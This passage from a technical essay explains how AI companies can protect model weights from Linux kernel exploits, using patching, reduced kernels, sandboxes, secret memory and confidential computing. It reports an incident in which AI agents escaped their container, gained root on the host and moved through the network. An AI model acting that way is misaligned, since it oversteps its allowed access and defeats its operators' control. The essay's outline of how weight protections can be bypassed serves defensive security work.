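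Exposing much less of the kernel made more difference. OpenAI also tried its exploits on the setup Google uses for kernelCTF, a contest that pays for breaking into a restricted Linux system. Only 21 root exploits and 25 information leaks worked there, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

Dividing the cost of the whole run by those 21 exploits gives about $57,800 each, which is 45 times the average on ordinary Linux and within the $20,000 to $70,000 that other hacking contests have paid for a similar exploit. The comparison is rough because contestants had already found many of the flaws that remain reachable in Google's setup, so its low count reflects years of scrutiny as well as a smaller attack surface. The agents might also have done better if OpenAI had aimed the search at that setup from the start.

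Even $57,800 is small next to the value of a frontier model, and it is less than a thousandth of the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4. A restricted kernel makes an attack harder and leaves fewer flaws to fix, but price alone will not deter a thief who wants the weights. The result of 21 was still remarkable, because all the kernelCTF contestants together had demonstrated 26 root exploits in 2026.

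Antipov reports that OpenAI advises releasing patches faster and isolating processes more strongly. The cost figures support both measures for a model server. Patches block the cheap, known exploits, and isolation keeps an intruder from reaching much of the kernel code that the other exploits target.

### More known flaws, and more fixes

The tools that find flaws also help developers fix them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a graph of security flaws fixed in each kernel release. TechSpot (2026) reports that releases 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 fixes each and the number has since climbed to nearly 2,000. Flaws found with AI account for much of the increase, and not all of them were found with American companies' unreleased models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including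 Linux.

A higher count does not mean the kernel has become less secure, because most of these flaws existed before anyone found them and each fix removes one. Many are also minor, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any fix that could affect security. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed the 481 kernel flaws published in the first weeks of July and concluded that none needed an emergency patch on servers in general. A few were urgent for particular setups, including one that let a virtual machine take over a host using AMD's memory encryption.

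The difficulty is the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair on a particular server. By the end of the ten-day project, developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws OpenAI found. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion, where attackers could read about them. Leong therefore overstates the progress in writing that OpenAI "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". People still have to review the patches that AI tools draft, so discovery is now faster than repair.

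A fix doesn't protect a server until someone installs it. In UCLA's (2026) timeline for Copy Fail, the kernel's security team received the report on 23 March and committed the fix on 1 April, four weeks before the public announcement. A working exploit appeared online within 24 hours of the announcement, and attacks had been reported by 30 April. For Dirty Frag, most distributions had no official patch on 8 May, according to the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026).

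An incident at OpenAI shows that AI agents can exploit this delay without human help. SecurityWeek reports that on 19 July 2026, agents working in a container identified a recently published flaw in the host's kernel, fetched and adapted the public exploit, gained root on the host, and then moved through the connected network. It does not report that they reached any weights. A prompt kernel update would have closed this route.

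Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, since developers can use the same models to remove flaws before they release new code, but they warn that the transition may be tumultuous. As of April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The long-run prediction is plausible for the kernel, which many well-resourced companies support, but a company with weights to protect this year has to plan for the transition.

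Model servers can be slow to update because each reboot interrupts service and requires reloading the weights. An operator with many servers can update a few at a time while the others handle users' requests. It should keep enough spare capacity to do this within a day of a serious vulnerability being announced. Where that is impossible, temporary mitigations like the one Cloudflare used against Copy Fail can protect servers until they are updated.

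### Removing what the server does not use

Most of the kernel supports hardware, file systems and network protocols that a given machine never uses. An operator who builds a kernel without that code also removes its flaws, including undiscovered ones.

Dirty Frag is a good example, because few model servers need IPsec in the kernel and fewer still need RxRPC. The University of Cologne advised administrators to disable the three modules involved and, when Fragnesia appeared five days later, to leave them disabled even on kernels with the Dirty Frag fix. A server that had never included the modules was safe from both flaws before either became public. For systems that depend on IPsec, Red Hat suggests stopping ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Those namespaces give a limited account access to kernel features that normally require root, so this restriction also helps against many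 unrelated flaws. It can break containers that run without root, so operators should test it first.

Distributions ship much of this code as modules that the kernel loads automatically when a program needs them. An ordinary user can therefore load vulnerable code into the kernel by requesting a feature that uses it. The modules_disabled setting prevents this after startup, which gives operators a second reason to use it.

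Blocking modules does not remove features built into the kernel, but operators can limit access to them with seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts the system calls a program can make. Bugcrowd recommends updating within 24 hours if untrusted programs can reach the interface behind Copy Fail, but considers the normal schedule sufficient where seccomp or a similar control already blocks access. A model server makes a fairly predictable set of system calls, so its operator can write a strict filter, provided someone updates it when the software changes.

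This approach did little against GhostLock. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) notes that all standard kernel builds contain the affected code, although systems that do not use certain locking features are less exposed. CloudLinux's *GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) Local Root Exploit* offers customers no protection other than the update. Every kernel has some code that every program needs, and a flaw in that code affects even the most carefully reduced server.

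The GPU driver is also hard to avoid. It is large, runs in kernel mode and accepts complicated requests from the model server, which usually runs under an ordinary account. OpenAI's run searched the Linux kernel's code, so its results do not show how many flaws NVIDIA's separate driver contains. Operators should update the driver as promptly as the kernel and give GPU access only to programs that need it.

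### Keeping untrusted code away from the host's kernel

Sandboxes limit how much of the host's kernel a program can reach. Ordinary containers help little because their programs use that kernel directly. Google's gVisor handles most system calls in a separate program, and Amazon's Firecracker runs programs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. According to Bugcrowd, programs in either kind of sandbox could not use Copy Fail to attack the host because they do not share its kernel.

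How well a virtual machine protects weights depends on which side of its boundary they are on. Suppose a company runs the model server inside a Firecracker virtual machine. An intruder who takes over that server and then exploits the guest's kernel can read all the memory in the virtual machine, including the weights, without breaking into the host.

The sandbox is more useful for the other tasks that many AI services let the model do, such as running code, opening uploaded files or browsing the web. These tasks are the most likely way in for an outsider. The company should run them in sandboxes, preferably on separate machines that never hold weights. An intruder there would need to escape the sandbox, cross the network and break into a model server before a kernel exploit on that server could help them.

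Hypervisors have flaws too. Mythos Preview found one in a hypervisor written in a language designed to prevent memory errors, and it let a virtual machine corrupt its host's memory. The model could crash the host but did not produce an exploit that took it over. A hypervisor exposes much less code to attackers than a full kernel does, so a separate virtual machine is still considerably safer than a container.

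### What a kernel exploit still does not give

An intruder in kernel mode controls the running operating system, but some protections lie outside it.

A restart removes the intruder's changes to kernel memory, and Secure Boot keeps a modified kernel from loading. But a program left on disk can exploit the flaw again each time the server starts, so responders should also install a fixed kernel and rebuild the disk from a trusted copy. Signed disk images, which the server checks as it reads them, make it harder to leave such a program behind. An intruder who can also exploit a firmware flaw may keep access even after a rebuild, and none of these steps recovers weights that have already left the company.

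An intruder who controls the host's kernel also cannot read memory that the processor encrypts against the host, unless they can defeat the hardware's protection.

An intruder with kernel access controls the server's own firewall and can ignore any cap on outbound traffic that the server enforces, but a cap in a network switch or separate gateway still applies. Under the 18.5 Mb/s cap from the earlier example, sending out a 200 GB model would still take a full day, however the intruder copied it from RAM. The gateway must have its own administrators and passwords, because an intruder with root on a model server will look for stored credentials that open other machines. The agents at OpenAI moved through the internal network after they gained root, so limits at the company's outer edge are not enough. A model server should be able to reach only the few internal machines it needs.

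Log records already sent to another machine are also safe, and may include the intruder's first login and the failed attempts before the exploit worked. Traffic measurements from the network and alerts that a server has stopped sending logs remain trustworthy throughout.

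## Secret memory areas and confidential virtual machines

Every restriction covered so far is a check inside the kernel, so an intruder in kernel mode can get around it. Other protections change how the memory is mapped or encrypted. Linux can remove pages from the direct map, which leaves most kernel code without an address for them, but this only slows down an intruder in kernel mode. Some processors can also encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's kernel never receives. This shuts out an intruder on the host, but not one inside the virtual machine.

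### Memory outside the direct map

A program can request such pages with memfd_secret, a system call added in Linux 5.14. According to the Arch Linux manual page *memfd_secret(2)*, it has been on by default since Linux 6.5. The call creates a file that exists only in RAM. The program maps the file, and when it first uses a page, the kernel adds that page to the program's page tables and removes it from the direct map.

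Suppose the model server in the earlier example keeps its weight in such a file. The server still reads the weight at `00007f3a20000010`, and the weight is still in RAM in plaintext at physical address `140000010`. But if the kernel tries to read it at `ffff888140000010`, the processor finds no valid page-table entry and reports a fault.

| Route | Result for a page of secret memory |
|---|---|
| AVML through `/proc/kcore` | Zeros |
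| LEMON | An error from the read helper |
| LiME | A fault that may crash the server |
| `/dev/mem` without STRICT_DEVMEM | Reads fail, but a mapping should still work |
| Crash dump | Probably included, unless the settings leave out programs' data |
| Debugger attached to the model server | Can still lead to the weights |

LEMON reads memory 2 MiB at a time, so a single page missing from the kernel's direct map could make it lose the whole 2 MiB block. Mapping `/dev/mem` creates a new page-table entry, and a crash kernel builds its own page tables, so neither method depends on that direct map.

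### Restoring the mapping

Mike Rapoport of IBM wrote `memfd_secret`. In *mm: introduce memfd_secret system call to create "secret" memory areas*, Rapoport explains that an intruder exploiting a kernel flaw would have to find the physical page, add a page-table entry that points to it, and then read it. Many exploits chain short pieces of existing kernel code, called gadgets. No single gadget can read secret memory, so the intruder needs at least three, which Rapoport considered too difficult for most standard attacks.

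Someone who can run their own code in kernel mode, for example by loading a module, faces a much smaller obstacle, because the kernel already contains the code to return pages to the direct map when a program releases them. In July, Jackman (2026), in *[PATCH v3 01/26] set_memory*, proposed a version in which restoring a page only changes bits in an existing entry and cannot fail.

An attacker with root may not need kernel mode to read secret memory. They can use a debugger to control the model server, which has access to its own secret memory. Operators who use memfd_secret should also block debuggers with Yama.

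### Buffers as large as a model

Secret memory suits an encryption key, which fits in a single page. A 200 GB model needs about 49 million pages of 4 KiB, and the kernel counts them all as locked memory and cannot move them or swap them to disk. An administrator can raise the limit on locked memory, but the pages then restrict how the kernel uses the rest of RAM.

Removing that many pages also takes work, because the kernel normally builds the direct map from large pages of 2 MiB or 1 GiB and has to split them to remove a small one. The page-table entries for the smaller pages of a 200 GB model would take up about 390 MB. After each removal, the kernel has to clear old translations from the TLB, the processor's cache of recent address lookups. Rapoport cited tests that found no compelling evidence that the largest pages were essential, so splitting them should slow the server only modestly.

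Jackman (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/26] mm*, proposed keeping a pool of pages that are already outside the direct map. An earlier version of these patches cut the time to fill a test virtual machine's memory from 1.04 seconds to 0.31.

The GPU is a bigger obstacle to keeping weights in secret memory. Before a GPU can copy data from host RAM, its driver normally pins the pages, fixing them in place and giving the device their addresses. The kernel doesn't allow secret memory to be pinned, so the model server would first have to copy the weights into an ordinary buffer, which is in the direct map. If the server reuses one small buffer and clears it after loading, a memory image can capture only a small part of the model at a time.

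To keep plaintext out of the file cache, the model server should read the encrypted file and decrypt it into secret memory itself. The manual page warns that programs cannot pass pointers to secret memory in system calls, but Rapoport describes a narrower limit that still lets the kernel copy data through the program's own addresses. Operators should test their loading code before relying on either account.

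On most GPU servers, secret memory is therefore worth using for keys. It is useful for the weights mainly when some of them stay in CPU RAM for a long time.

### Removing a whole virtual machine from the host's direct map

Linux developers want to protect virtual machines in a similar way with guest_memfd, a type of memory file made for virtual machines. The protection would cover everything in the virtual machine, including its file cache and load buffers, so the operator would not need to change the model server.

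The patches date from July 2024 and had reached their eleventh version by March 2026. Kalyazin (2026), in *[PATCH v11 00/16] Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*, presents them mainly as a defence against Spectre and similar flaws, in which a processor briefly runs instructions it should not and leaves traces of secret data. About 60 percent of such flaws depend on the kernel having the data mapped. The patches would also make `/proc/kcore` on the host return zeros for the guest's memory.

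*More efficient removal of pages from the direct map* (Corbet, 2026) explains why kernel developers had not yet accepted the patches. Clearing the TLB on every processor is slow, and memory-management developers did not want to let loadable modules, which can include Linux's own hypervisor KVM, change the direct map. KVM needs some access to guest memory to emulate devices, so the patches map that memory into the ordinary process that runs the guest. Root on the host could therefore still try to read the memory by attaching a debugger to that process.

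### How a processor hides a guest from its host

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt a virtual machine's memory, so restoring a page-table entry no longer reveals its contents. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, describes a hypervisor that still schedules the guest and handles its input and output but never has the memory key. The protection works as follows:

1. When the host starts a guest, the processor creates an encryption key for it. AMD uses a separate security processor on the chip. Intel uses the TDX module, a small signed program that runs in a protected processor mode.
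2. The key stays in the chip's memory-encryption hardware, where the host's software cannot read it.
3. When the guest writes to a private page, the hardware encrypts the data on its way to RAM. When the guest reads the page, the hardware decrypts it.
4. The processor keeps track of which guest owns each page, so that the host cannot quietly alter a page or swap it for another.

When the host's kernel reads a guest's page, the result depends on the hardware. On SEV-SNP, a read normally returns ciphertext, and newer AMD chips can hide even the ciphertext. LiME on the host can therefore copy every page of the guest's private memory without obtaining any weights. Corbet warns that touching encrypted guest memory can also raise a machine-check exception, a hardware error that can crash the server.

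The company's responders lose the same access. A hypervisor snapshot, otherwise the cleanest way to image a virtual machine, no longer contains readable guest memory, so responders need a method that works inside the guest and must prepare it in advance.

A guest also shares some unencrypted pages with its host to exchange network and disk data. The weights must therefore still be encrypted when they arrive from the disk, and the guest has to decrypt them into private memory.

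### Extending the protection to the GPU

Encrypting RAM does little if the guest then sends plaintext weights to an unprotected GPU. The confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs encrypts the connection between the guest and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the guest's driver encrypts data before placing it in buffers that the GPU can reach, so the host sees only ciphertext there and on the PCIe link. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them. The mode turns off detailed profiling, which could otherwise leak protected data.

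Asad and Grunseid write that the weights also stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the mode encrypts includes only transfers and commands. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says this type of accelerator keeps unencrypted data in private memory that outsiders cannot read. The weights on the GPU therefore depend on the chip's access controls for protection.

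Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The CPU passes on ciphertext, so host RAM never contains plaintext weights. In NVIDIA's mode, as Asad and Grunseid describe it, a confidential guest handles plaintext on the CPU, so the weights can still appear in the guest's RAM.

### Releasing the key only to a known guest

An encrypted guest is useful only if the weights go to the right one. A dishonest administrator could start an ordinary virtual machine, or a confidential one with software that leaks the weights, and request the decryption key. Attestation prevents this with a signed report from the hardware on what it has started. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key release works like this:

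1. The company builds the guest image and records its measurement, a set of hashes that changes if the image does.
2. It encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key management system (KMS) outside the guest.
3. When the guest starts, the hardware measures it.
4. The guest creates a temporary key pair and obtains a signed report that contains the measurement and the public key.
5. The KMS checks that the signature leads back to a trusted manufacturer and that the measurement is on its approved list.
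6. The KMS encrypts the weight key with the guest's public key and sends it back. The host can pass the message along but cannot decrypt it.
7. The guest recovers the key and decrypts the weights in its private memory.

When the guest uses a GPU, the company should also require a valid report from the GPU before it releases the key.

Attestation can make the kernel restrictions a condition of receiving the weights. If the measurement covers the kernel, its boot parameters and the initrd, an intruder who removes the lockdown parameter and reboots the guest changes the measurement. The KMS then does not release the key, so the guest comes back up without the weights.

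The KMS becomes an obvious target, since a cloud administrator who can edit its rules may need only one change to approve another machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the KMS offline until a guest needs it. They also advise withdrawing approval from old guest images with known flaws, because a thief could start one and exploit it after it receives the key.

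### Root inside the guest

Suppose a company runs its model in a TDX guest on a rented server. A cloud employee with root on the host images all of the server's RAM and obtains none of the guest's private data. An outsider then uses a malformed request to take over the model server's account, and a kernel flaw to become root inside the guest. If the guest's kernel provides `/proc/kcore`, the intruder can run AVML there. The kernel reads its own direct map, the hardware decrypts each page as it would for any other guest software, and the image contains plaintext weights.

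Attestation would not reveal this attack, because the attestation report describes the software that the guest loaded at launch and the intruder changed the guest afterwards. NVIDIA's *Trust &amp; Threat Model* accordingly lists host administrators among the threats that its confidential deployment stops, but excludes vulnerable model-serving code inside the guest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name the guest's Linux kernel as one of the components whose flaws endanger the weights.

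The guest therefore needs the same restrictions as a physical server: confidentiality mode, no module signing key, no module loading after startup, and prompt kernel updates. These are easier to apply in a guest because it needs few drivers and the company can build its image for one purpose. The image should also leave out remote login, because an administrator with root in the guest can read the weights even when the hardware protects them from the host.

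### What it costs to run a model this way

Published measurements differ widely, mostly because of hardware and software settings. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google Cloud. In confidential mode, the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8 percent for the smaller model and 27.8 percent for the larger. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, calculated relative to confidential throughput. Relative to ordinary throughput, the losses are 15 and 17.5 percent.

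| Setup | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200, unmodified software | Inference | About 35–39% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. However, they compared both modes on the same machine and explain where the time goes. Each task that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and generating one token can require well over a hundred tasks. In a synthetic test, each step took 2.41 times as long as in ordinary mode when its tasks were sent separately, and 1.04 times as long when they were grouped into one submission.

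Loading the weights is not a serious problem either. Encrypted transfers ran at about 10 GB per second for each GPU, so eight GPUs could in theory load a 200 GB model in 2.5 seconds.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity on similar H100 systems, which is a sensible starting point for a company that has not tuned its software. On Blackwell, a well-tuned service should lose so little performance that the loss no longer justifies leaving valuable weights unprotected from the host.

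### Who recommends and offers it

RAND recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, subject to conditions. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, the hardware must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the protected environment and stay there, and the company must specify, audit and sign the code that runs there. A standard cloud KMS does not meet the key condition because it holds keys outside the guest.

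In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published their design for protecting both model weights and users' data. The design is not evidence that Anthropic serves its own models this way. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all offered confidential computing by then, although AWS's Nitro system uses Amazon's own isolation technology. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the AI company's Model Vault Encrypted service, which runs models in a TDX or SEV-SNP guest with confidential GPUs and uses Intel's attestation service.

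### Attacks that need hands on the server

Researchers have broken these protections several times since 2025. In October 2025, a team demonstrated TEE.fail, which records traffic between the processor and DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot and must also control the host's kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). WireTap and Battering RAM were similar, earlier attacks on older DDR4 memory.

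TEE.fail exploits the fact that Intel and AMD encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which lets an attacker recognise repeated values. Weights vary too much to be easily read directly this way. The greater danger is that an attacker could steal attestation keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted these keys even from fully updated machines. With a stolen key, an attacker could forge an attestation report for an unprotected guest, and the KMS might then send that guest the weight key. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

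Intel (2025) replied that it does not promise protection against physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. Their hardware alone therefore does not meet RAND's condition on physical attacks, and a company aiming for SL4 also has to guard the servers. In September 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported DDRop, another hardware attack on both companies' chips, which breaks the protection by silently dropping writes to memory.

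### Attacks that need only control of the host

Software attacks are more worrying for weights, because a remote intruder or dishonest administrator may be able to carry them out. Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, misdirects memory traffic inside AMD chips while the server starts. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack gave a malicious host full access to a SEV-SNP guest's memory and could forge attestation reports, with a 100 percent success rate.

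Other flaws give the host less. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes an attack on AMD processors that tampers with a guest's execution without reading its plaintext memory. AMD rated it low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025. TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory a TDX guest uses. The trace does not contain the weights' values, but it could expose secrets that affect which addresses a program reads. AMD's response, also titled *TDXRay*, classed such techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and advised developers to write code whose behaviour does not depend on secret data.

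Fixes can take months to reach servers. AMD listed fixes dated August 12, 2026 for Skyfall and Mior, two further attacks on SEV-SNP, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November and December. Operators then have to wait for their server maker to release an update.

A KMS can refuse guests on machines with old firmware, and it should accept reports only from chips that the company has registered, so that a thief can't use an attestation key stolen from some other machine. Both rules can fail if the thief can extract secrets from a registered chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan server processors that recovers the seed behind their attestation keys. With that seed, an attacker could sign reports that show newer firmware than the machine runs. A company that does not trust the host's administrators should therefore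 not release weights to a Milan server based on its attestation report alone.
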